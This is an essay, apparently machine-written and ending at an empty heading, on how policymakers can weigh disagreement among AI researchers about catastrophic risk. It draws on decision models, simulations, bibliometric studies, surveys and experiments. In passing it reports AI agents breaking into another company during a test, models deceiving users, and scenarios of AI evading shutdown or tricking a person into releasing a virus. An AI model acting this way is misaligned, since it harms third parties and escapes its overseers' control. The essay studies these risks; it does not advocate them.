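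Every probability calculated so far is at least 10%, so she should adopt this measure however she counts the experts. They may argue about the danger for years without giving her a reason to change her mind. But if the loss were only $2 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and she would act on a 7–3 split among independent experts but not on the same split between two camps.

Disagreement about whether the measure works can change her decision even when the experts agree about the danger. If the measure has a probability *e* of working, she should act only if *p* exceeds *C*/(*e* × *L*). With the $20 billion loss, a measure with a 20% chance of working is worth taking only if the danger is more than 25% likely. With a 4% chance of working, the threshold is 125%, so she should reject the measure even if every expert is certain of the danger. A measure may also backfire. According to one forum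 essay, technical safety research does so when there is no regulation. If a measure backfires, a greater danger is a stronger reason against it.

By this reasoning, the dispute over whether to halt AI development or engineer safer systems could do more to stop a government from acting than the gap between a researcher who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 10%. The rule assumes that the policymaker can put a figure on the loss and has to decide now. If waiting would do little harm and the experts will soon know more, their disagreement is a good reason to delay. It is also hard to put a figure on human extinction. Anyone who makes *L* large enough can justify almost any measure that might work, so a sceptic will want to argue about *p* and *e* instead.

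### Temporary disagreement among researchers

In the models so far, experts give their answers only once. Real researchers keep collecting evidence, and their disagreements affect what they collect. Zollman (2007) studied this with a model that two economists had devised. The model can be illustrated with doctors who have an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, sees how her patients do, and shares the results with the colleagues she is in contact with. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

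When researchers share all their results, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can mislead everyone at once. If they all go back to the old one, nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Zollman found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, because some of them keep testing the unpopular option. But such a community takes longer to reach the right answer.

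This benefit depends on the disagreement ending. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can keep a community diverse for a useful period, but that with both, the members never agree. The benefit also depends on the problem being hard. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) report in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that the benefit appeared in later simulations only when there were few scientists, small studies or little difference between the options.

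Alignment research is hard, and it is useful that its schools do not all take the same approach. But some of these schools hold strong prior convictions and pay little attention to each other's work, and that combination prevented agreement in the model. Alignment researchers also have less reason to expect evidence to end their disputes, because they get no feedback like that of the model's doctors, who see every round whether their patients recover.

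### Real results, selectively passed on

Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers and a propagandist to the same model. They wanted to know whether the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer could have worked even on people who reason well. In their version, the new option really is better, and a round of the model goes as follows:

1. Scientists who favour the new option test it a fixed number of times, then share their results with the scientists they are connected to.
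2. Each policymaker, who does no research and starts out sceptical, receives the results of some of the scientists.
3. The propagandist looks through all the scientists' results, picks out those that happen to favour the old option, and sends them to every policymaker.
4. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule.

The propagandist relies on honest studies that point the wrong way by chance. Nobody invents or alters any data. If the new option succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about a quarter of the studies will make it look worse than the old one. In many simulations, the scientists correctly agreed that the new option was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

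Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new option was far superior, and when studies were large. If each policymaker listened to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the field often made policymakers do worse, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from. Running fewer, larger studies with the same resources gave the propagandist fewer such results.

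Suppose seven of the ten AI experts say yes and three say no, and the policymaker asks three of them, two of whom say yes. Their advice alone would raise her estimate from 10% to 21%. Then a lobbyist who opposes regulation sends her the opinions of the other two experts who said no. She has now heard two yeses and three noes, all sincere, and her estimate falls to about 4.5%. If she had heard all ten experts, it would have been 77%.

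The policymaker makes this mistake because she treats the lobbyist's selection as a fair sample, and the propagandist's success in the model depends on policymakers doing the same. If she knew that there were ten experts and that the lobbyist reports every no and nothing else, she could infer that the other five said yes and still arrive at 77%. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust for selection in a similar way, but warn that sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can produce lasting polarisation.

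This model partly supports those who want AI researchers to settle their differences. When the propagandist influences policymakers more than the scientists do, a long scientific debate gives him more rounds in which to find stray results, so policymakers are better off if the scientists agree quickly. But the same delay can help the scientists reach the truth. Wu and O'Connor (2023) also warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that anything that keeps a field diverse can do harm if it prevents quick agreement on a successful theory.

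But agreement among scientists is not enough, because policymakers in the model could still end up wrong about a question that the scientists had settled correctly. The model is also no reason for researchers to hide their doubts. In another version, the propagandist misleads policymakers by running his own sound studies and publishing only the convenient ones. Researchers who hid dissent to keep lobbyists from using it would be selecting what policymakers see in the same way.

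Well-meaning people can have a weaker version of the propagandist's effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. A committee that invites one AI expert from each side runs a similar risk. It hears one yes and one no, so its estimate stays at 10% whether the field is split 7–3 or 9–1.

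### Advice from experts with their own aims

The models so far assume that experts answer sincerely. Economists have also studied experts who know the truth but shade their advice to get the policy they want. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) imagine a decision-maker who must choose a point on a scale, such as how strict to make a rule. Two experts know exactly which point is best, but each wants her to choose a somewhat higher or lower one. They speak in turn, each hears the other, and everyone knows which way each expert leans.

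An expert consulted alone will reveal only roughly which policy is best, because the policymaker would discount anything more precise. Adding a second expert who leans the same way does not help, because the first can exaggerate a little, confident that the second will go along with it. In one example, the policymaker's average squared error is 0.0083 if she consults only the less biased expert, and at least 0.0247 if the advice of both affects her choice.

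Experts who lean in opposite directions can keep each other honest. Suppose the best level of strictness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the first expert wants 0.4 and the second wants 0.6. The decision-maker follows the first expert unless the second names a figure at least 0.2 higher, in which case she follows the second. If the first says 0.4, the second can say 0.6 and get what he wants. If the first truthfully says 0.5, the second would have to say at least 0.7, which is no closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is, so he gains nothing by objecting. The first expert therefore does best by telling the truth.

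With these biases, the method reveals the best point whenever that point is below 0.8. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version of the paper, adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the best point wherever it lies.

The method fails if both experts are extremists, meaning that each would prefer one end of the scale whatever the facts. On this account, a policymaker learns nothing from hearing one person who would ban advanced AI regardless of the evidence and another who would reject every rule. She would do better to replace at least one of them with someone whose recommendation depends on the evidence.

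Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that even very biased experts can reveal everything they know when a decision involves more than one issue. The decision-maker believes each expert only on questions where that expert's interests match her own. An earlier draft, Battaglini (1999), begins with the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules supplied evidence about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, and Congress learned a good deal from hearing both. The result requires a decision-maker who knows the experts' biases, and two experts whose biases point in neither the same nor directly opposite directions.

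It also assumes that she can carry out any combination of recommendations. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) describes a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other favours the military, so she asks each about the item the other favours. If their figures add up to more than the budget, she cannot follow both, and she may have no response that would deter them from exaggerating. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when options are limited in this way, experts with large biases in sufficiently different directions will not reveal everything.

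An official dividing an AI regulator's budget between discrimination audits and tests for catastrophic misuse would face the same limit. Under this method, she should ask the safety researcher how much to spend on audits and the ethics researcher how much to spend on tests for catastrophic misuse, because neither has a motive to inflate the other's share. But each would then be advising her on the subject they know less about, a further problem that these models exclude by assuming that both experts know everything.

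## Measurements of how divided the field is

To weigh expert opinion, a policymaker has to know how the experts are split and how independently they reached their views. There is now some data on both for AI researchers. Several surveys record what researchers believe, and two studies of published papers measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together and discuss each other's ideas.

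### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that used at least one term from their lists of safety and ethics vocabulary, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and mixed if it used terms from both, which only 9.5% did.

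They then linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper in the collection. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. When they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, they almost never got a figure that high. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with random labels.

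Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is less impressive than it sounds. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the figure in their results is for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. With random safety and ethics labels, the share was 86.4%. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, and they would do so even if there were no divide between the two groups.

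Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used terms from both lists, which also fits badly with the picture of two sealed camps. One stray keyword was enough to put an author in this group, so the figure exaggerates how many people work on both subjects. The study also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, so it may miss some of the isolation and some of the contact between the camps. People usually write papers with colleagues and students, so two researchers who have never worked together may still agree.

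### Silence and open conflict

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether researchers discuss the other side at all. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers, and distinguished four ways of dealing with the divide:

- radical confrontation, in which authors try to discredit the other side;
- disengagement, in which they refuse to deal with its arguments;
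- compartmentalised coexistence, in which each side follows its own agenda and acknowledges the other only in words;
- critical bridging, in which they set out their differences and look for problems to work on together.

To sort the papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score reflects how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The researchers counted 3 or 4 as high and left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

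| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Silence about the other field is therefore about a hundred times as common as open conflict. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side, which fits Häggström's impression that the ethics side was telling the safety side to be quiet. Researchers who discuss the other field seldom reject its concerns outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model record the stances that the 163 engaged or integrated papers took on particular risks and remedies. Only 1.4% of the 1,254 recorded stances were objections, although nobody independently checked the model's classifications.

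Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, but most of them may simply be about something else. A researcher who tests whether an image classifier works on noisy pictures, for example, has no particular reason to mention hiring discrimination. "Disengagement" is therefore too strong a word for most of these omissions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as deliberate refusal, but their method assigns it to any paper with two low scores.

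The model's scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers by hand and compared their ratings with the model's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations for the ratings they disagreed with and changed their own if convinced, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive its explanations were. Still, even if the model had missed as many hostile papers as it found, they would make up less than 2% of the total.

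Papers that engage with both fields mostly discuss values. Around a third of the confrontational and bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share deal with teaching AI systems what people want. None of these 91 papers covers resistance to hostile attacks, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. So a legislator is likely to find researchers in the two fields quarreling over whose values AI should serve, but will probably find them ignoring each other's work on how to make a model harder to attack.

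### Opinions about the risk

The largest survey of opinion is run by AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026. The Czech news site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, from 1,489 answers.

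Medians don't show how widely researchers' answers vary. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles from what is evidently the same survey. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". One of his readers disagreed, arguing that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same policy as a 17% chance. That holds for precautions with few downsides, but not necessarily for a measure as disruptive as a long worldwide halt.

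How much researchers seem to disagree also depends on the question. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. The survey's organiser replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics had misunderstood the method and underrated it. Only about a tenth of the people contacted for the latest round replied, so the result could be too high or too low. Self-selection can have large effects. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

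The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that collects precise predictions from AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and later checks them. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Experts differ widely even about an event with clear criteria. In spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of an article by that news agency, calls the institute's polling the best attempt at forecasting AI. It says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are still worrying.

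*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for agreement through a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and saw the group's responses before answering again. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. This list includes worries from both sides of the safety–ethics divide. The experts also judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, but they counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction. Because a Delphi study encourages people to converge, its pooled ratings are a better guide to what experts can jointly accept than to how divided they were at the start.

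Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, which is far from a consensus.

### Differences between research communities

Few surveys report the answers of different communities separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest, with 111 respondents divided into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the table, "AGI" means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

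| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
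| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Every group leans the same way on the last two statements. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field's abstract gives 78%), and industry respondents were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The groups differ most on how serious the danger is and whether people could simply switch off a dangerous system.

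These averages come from very few people. Only about 10% of those who received the survey replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements. "Industry" is also a rough proxy for the capabilities community, since many engineers in industry do not work on making AI more powerful.

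Field had no category for governance researchers, so the best evidence about them is anecdotal. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, and acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more but stays because he thinks his work directly reduces the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the risk at about 50%, says the companies could stop on their own without waiting for one another. People who are all very worried can therefore give a minister quite different advice.

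### What drives the disagreement

Field found that beliefs about AI tend to come in two clusters. People who think future AI will be a tool without goals of its own also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that someone can always turn a system off. People who expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation are more likely to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are correlations between answers, and many people will hold beliefs from both clusters.

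Field suspects that ignorance explains part of the scepticism. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gain power. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also had respondents read one of four articles, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change in their views.

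A longer attempt at persuasion had much the same result. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant worked 31.

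Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

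Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Their main disagreement was also not about the near future. The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

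Most of the gap came from expectations about the more distant future. The two groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

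The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the original dispute was therefore about timing and how bad an outcome has to be to count.

The institute also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether their own peers had changed their minds. It thought this was most likely because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means researchers in the same camp do not form their opinions independently.

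The gap between typical AI researchers is probably smaller, because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly and most of the sceptics were forecasters with no special knowledge of AI. The evidence has also changed since 2023, and the same people might start with different estimates today.

### Theory and experiment within alignment

Alignment researchers also disagree about how far to trust theoretical arguments. Field describes this using AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones.

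A similar disagreement reached the general public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, who objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, described a scenario in which an AI tricks someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a virus takes many steps in the right order and under the right conditions, and that the attempt would more likely fail.

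Events with current models may give the two approaches more common ground. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes that this is partly what people worried about extinction had long feared. The break-in is good evidence that agents pursuing a goal may do things nobody authorised, but much weaker evidence on whether a more capable system could kill everyone, which Khlaaf and Larsen were debating.

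Researchers who run experiments also have doubts about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the most common theme in papers with some engagement or integration between the fields was what safety claims and tests can establish. About three-quarters of such papers from each side addressed it. For instance, two safety researchers warned that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not".

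Alignment researchers' estimates of the danger vary a lot, partly because they answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's figure for the next decade beside Irving's 50%, which has no time limit, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure is for the next three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so someone who expected governments to act could accept it and still think the overall risk much lower. Estimates differed even among 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities who answered the same question in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. They were attending a summit on the subject, so they are hardly typical of AI researchers.

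### More than two camps

Measuring division means sorting people into categories, and some researchers think the usual categories are wrong. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that "ethics" and "alignment" are stereotypes that many people do not fit. Researchers also disagree about open-source models, the power of large companies, whether recent progress is a real leap, and how far anyone can steer technology. Their views on these questions may correlate with the ethics–alignment split, but many hold combinations that belong to neither side. Political and demographic differences also cut across the split. Bristow and colleagues think traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and that people may start to behave like the stereotypes if they hear them often enough.

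They argue from examples, not a survey, but some of the measurements support them. Half the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used both vocabularies. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about, and this belief was largely unrelated to the others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assumed two fields for convenience and left out "sociotechnical" safety research, which tries to combine them. Sorting every paper into one of two categories will produce two camps even if the field isn't divided that way.

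However, the hostility is real enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, and the names of everyone who had advised them, because the subject was sensitive. Some of the worst hostility appears on social media and in forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not cover, so academic papers may make the field look calmer than it is.

Quarrels outside the journals may matter more to policymakers. A legislator is far more likely to come across a heated exchange in the news than 3,373 papers whose authors ignore each other, so she may think the field is more hostile than its publications suggest. Or she may meet only one camp and not realise there is a dispute. None of these studies measured which of these happens, because they questioned researchers or counted their papers. Surveys of people closer to government tend to cover other topics. In the Institute for Security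 and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), for example, most of the national-security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. That result doesn't show how divided they thought researchers were.

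## Experiments and surveys on reactions to expert disagreement

An experiment could show whether legislators notice or care that AI researchers are divided. Experimenters would randomly assign legislators to read either advice from experts who agree or similar advice with some experts dissenting, then compare the two groups' reactions. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be chance would be due to the dissent.

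Researchers have seldom tested how officials react to expert disagreement. Most experiments on such disagreement use members of the public, and most experiments on officials show them undisputed evidence.

### Officials and undisputed evidence

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States. It presented established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. The study compared officials who had seen the findings with officials who had not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing them. In both comparisons, policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, even when it was unwelcome. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues) found the published results "nearly perfectly replicable".

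This is evidence against the view that politicians accept only advice that suits them. It does not show how they treat contested advice, because Lee presented the findings as settled.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a similar experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. Each read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. For example, the strong message on cash assistance cited reviews of American programmes that found no link between receiving cash and working less, while the weak one cited a local news story about a scheme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly changed it.

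These officials did not see experts disagree either. However, the strong messages combined several advantages, including consistent results across multiple studies, so agreement may explain part of the effect.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, used a conjoint experiment to measure how much different features of a programme affect whether officials would recommend it. The participants, 1,713 employees of American cities and counties, saw pairs of programmes with randomly varied descriptions and said which they would recommend. A programme with a large effect was 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than one with no effect. Testing it with a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Favourable political conditions added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones.

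Some descriptions mentioned a repeat of the original study, the closest this experiment came to conflicting findings. The repeat made a meaningful difference only if it found a larger effect than the original. Officials also thought that programmes with large effects had better research behind them, even when the research was otherwise the same. If they treat claims about AI similarly, they may remember the most dramatic estimate and pay little attention to how researchers reached it or who contests it. But only 2.5% of participants held elected office, and only 0.7% of those invited took part. Two studies with different results are also much less conspicuous than two scientists arguing.

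At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators how much the world would warm by 2100, then gave them a statistical summary of climate models' forecasts. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs, but those who saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range moved further towards the forecasts. This supports the view that policymakers can use disagreement when they see it in detail. However, the estimates came from models rather than individual experts. They differed only over the amount of warming, and the disagreement involved no accusations of bad faith.

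### Small minorities and consensus messages

In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported experimental evidence that even a small sceptical minority of scientists could greatly affect Americans' beliefs about environmental problems and their support for regulation. Counting experts would not justify such a strong reaction. For the imaginary policymaker who consults ten independent experts, one dissenter lowers her confidence only from 99.8% to 99%. Real people may take any mention of dissenters to mean that the question is still open.

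In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler told participants how many experts were on each side of various questions. Compared with participants who saw only these counts, those who also read a comment from each side were less able to distinguish questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were split. Hearing one AI researcher from each side could therefore mislead a committee even if the chair announces how the whole field is divided.

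Admitting uncertainty seems less risky than disagreeing openly. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, while stating a probability or a margin of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped. So an AI researcher who puts a risk at 5% to 20% probably loses less credibility than two researchers who give firm figures of 5% and 20% and dismiss each other's estimates.

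If dissent reduces support for a policy, news of agreement should increase it. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and argued that this increased support for action. They called the perceived consensus a "gateway belief" because they thought that people who see scientists as united become more convinced and more worried, and then support action. Dan Kahan, a law professor, reanalysed their data and found that the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement but made no meaningful difference to their own belief in climate change or their support for action. Other critics object that such campaigns keep the argument on the science when many opponents are worried about costs or government power.

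In a larger study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested a message about the scientific consensus on climate change with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The message considerably improved people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

These results give little reason to expect that a united front of AI researchers would change policy by itself. AI researchers also have no equivalent of climate science's 97% figure to announce, at least about extinction. They could truthfully publicise agreement on narrower points, such as the 77% in Field's survey who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the climate experiments suggest that this would mostly change what people think researchers believe.

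People's reactions to disagreement also depend on who is objecting. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Participants read a scientist's claim, followed by an objection from someone with or without relevant expertise and with or without a vested interest. All three groups trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the objector lacked relevant expertise. A vested interest affected how far the students believed the claim, but the other two groups largely ignored it.

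These samples are small, but the pattern is unfavorable for AI researchers who want a united front. Some of the people who dismiss the danger, such as LeCun, are clearly experts, so readers could not discount their objections as amateur. If most readers overlook vested interests, pointing out that a critic works for an AI company may not help much.

### Disputes over evidence and disputes over values

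Horvath and Mabbett (2024) distinguish three kinds of disagreement in *Exploring citizens' responses to science in public policy through natural language processing*. In disagreements between "epistemic peers", both sides accept scientific methods but interpret results differently or come from different disciplines. In "orthogonal" disagreements, people dispute whether science should settle the question, or whether other knowledge, such as experience of a policy's costs, should count too. In "anti-science" disagreements, one side deeply distrusts science.

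Horvath and Mabbett analysed British newspaper stories about genetically modified crops and about Clean Air Zones, where drivers of polluting vehicles pay a charge. In the stories about crops, both supporters and opponents relied heavily on scientific language. In the stories about Clean Air Zones, scientific words counted for less than half as much in identifying an opponent's text as in identifying a supporter's, and opponents wrote more about tax, traffic and business. They found no good evidence of anti-science disagreement in either case.

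In a survey, 1,596 people in the UK rated the authority behind a policy on five-point scales. Expert support for the policy raised the authority's perceived competence by 0.24 to 0.30 points on average. Opponents of genetically modified crops also rated the authority as more competent when it had scientific backing. For Clean Air Zones, only supporters did, so scientific advice did not bring the two sides closer.

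Horvath and Mabbett conclude that more science can build consensus when both sides already argue from evidence, but can polarise people when one side thinks the experts are answering the wrong question. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two policies that differ in many other ways, and nobody in the survey saw experts disagree. In a separate experiment, respondents compared research programmes in which the experts had either reached a consensus or still needed to work on the problem. Consensus made no difference to how competent the researchers seemed. Respondents cared more about public funding and local involvement. This result may differ from Aklin and Urpelainen's because saying that more work is needed is much milder than naming scientists who reject the conclusion.

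Bengio and LeCun have a peer disagreement about how dangerous AI will become, and better evidence could in principle bring them closer. The complaint that talk of catastrophe neglects people whom AI is already hurting is an orthogonal disagreement, partly about whose problems should come first. Another test showing that a model can deceive its users would not answer that complaint and might strengthen the impression that safety researchers are not listening.

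In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) tested whether scientists keep more trust when they separate their findings from their policy advice. The study covered three German controversies (pandemic school closures, domestic flights and the shooting of wolves), with about 2,000 participants for each. Every participant read a news item in which one scientist reported a finding and recommended a policy. In the "epistocrat" version, the scientist claimed that the research left no doubt about what politicians must do. In the "honest broker" version, he saw good reasons for the policy but said that society had to weigh them against other concerns.

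Participants trusted the honest broker about 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale in the disputes over flights and wolves. Nearly all of the gain came from people who disliked his recommendation, and among those most opposed it was between half and three-quarters of a standard deviation. The effects were smaller in the schools dispute, where participants had already heard a year of argument. When the scientist in that dispute recommended keeping schools open, people who agreed with him trusted him slightly less if he acted as an honest broker.

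This suggests that AI researchers' disagreements over policy will do less damage to the credibility of their findings if they present their findings and their policy views separately. Doing so may also make them less influential. Post and Bienzeisler did not measure whether participants changed their minds about the policy, and they acknowledge that the epistocrat might be more persuasive.

Their schools experiment also came close to testing disagreement directly, but each participant read only one of two opposing experts, so it could not show how people react to hearing both. Some participants read about an epidemiologist who wanted schools closed because of infections, and others read about a child psychiatrist who wanted them open because children were suffering. Both experts could have been right about the facts, as in Sarewitz's account of environmental disputes.

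### From citizens to officials

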